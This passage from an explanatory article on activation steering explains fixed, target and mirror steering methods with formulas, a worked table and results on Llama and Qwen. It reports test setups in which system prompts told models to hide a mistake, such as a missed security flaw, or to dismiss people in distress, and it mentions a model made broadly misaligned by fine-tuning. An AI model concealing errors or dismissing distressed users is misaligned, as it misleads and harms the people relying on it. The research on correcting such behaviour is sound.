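Braun and colleagues got the best balance between effect and damage by combining a prompt with a steering vector at moderate strength. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting sentiment by half a point took a strength of about 1.5 with the vector alone, but 0.5 with a matching prompt. Adding the prompt increased the damage at any given strength, so the benefit comes from being able to use a lower strength.

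### Steering only where it is needed

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation. If one activation has 0 units of politeness and another has 4, adding 5 produces 5 and 9, so the steering strength alone doesn't determine how polite the result will be.

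One remedy is to apply the vector conditionally. Braun and colleagues skipped any token whose activation was already further along the steering direction than the average for examples with the trait. This reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened control.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) also vary the size of the addition in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They train a simple classifier to distinguish activations in honest answers from those in dishonest ones, which gives a unit-length direction v̂ and a boundary m. For each token, they compute the position of the activation h along that direction, ρ = v̂ · h, and change the activation only if ρ is below m.

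Their target method moves the token to a chosen position s:

h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂

Their mirror method reflects it across the boundary, in the simplest case by

h' = h + 2(m − ρ)v̂.

The table shows where each method moves a token when dishonest answers average −1, honest answers average 5, the boundary is 2 and the target is 5. The fixed vector adds 6, the distance between the two averages.

| Position before | Fixed vector | Target method | Mirror method |
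|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

All three methods correct a typical dishonest token, but the fixed vector also pushes honest tokens far beyond the normal range. The target method turns each token it changes into (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)h + sv̂, which is a rank-one weight change plus a bias. It therefore does more than ordinary steering and resembles a LoRA update that applies only to tokens below the boundary.

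Herbster and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B with system prompts that told them to hide a mistake, such as a missed security flaw, or to dismiss people in distress. In Llama, all three methods restored much of the honesty or compassion in single answers while keeping the text coherent. But the fixed vector lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at the settings the researchers had chosen as best. The mirror method preserved general ability most consistently.

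The fixed vector also did worst in long conversations. It caused the most repetition, and its compassionate answers became less coherent over ten turns. The mirror method stayed closest to the unsteered model's level of repetition.

The conditional methods also worked outside the original test. On the honesty benchmark MASK, the target method raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. In a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data, the same direction raised the score from 46.2% to 79.4%. The main results for these tests don't include the fixed vector, so they don't show how much of the improvement depends on the condition.

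A condition on when to steer can fail if its boundary is in the wrong place. In Llama, many activations from ordinary questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method changed text that needed no correction and lowered the model's general ability. The mirror method moves tokens near the boundary only slightly, which probably explains why it did less harm.

Another remedy is to add the vector at fewer token positions, as in the earlier experiments that steered only the last token of the prompt or a small share of the tokens during reasoning. This avoids editing most activations directly, but the researcher has to know which positions matter.

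These remedies change when or how strongly the vector is applied, but every correction still lies along one direction. Some tasks, such as the mathematics problems on which LoRA closed the gap left by fixed vectors, need different directions for different inputs. The quadratic method for truthful answers is one way to supply them, since it computes a new direction from each activation.
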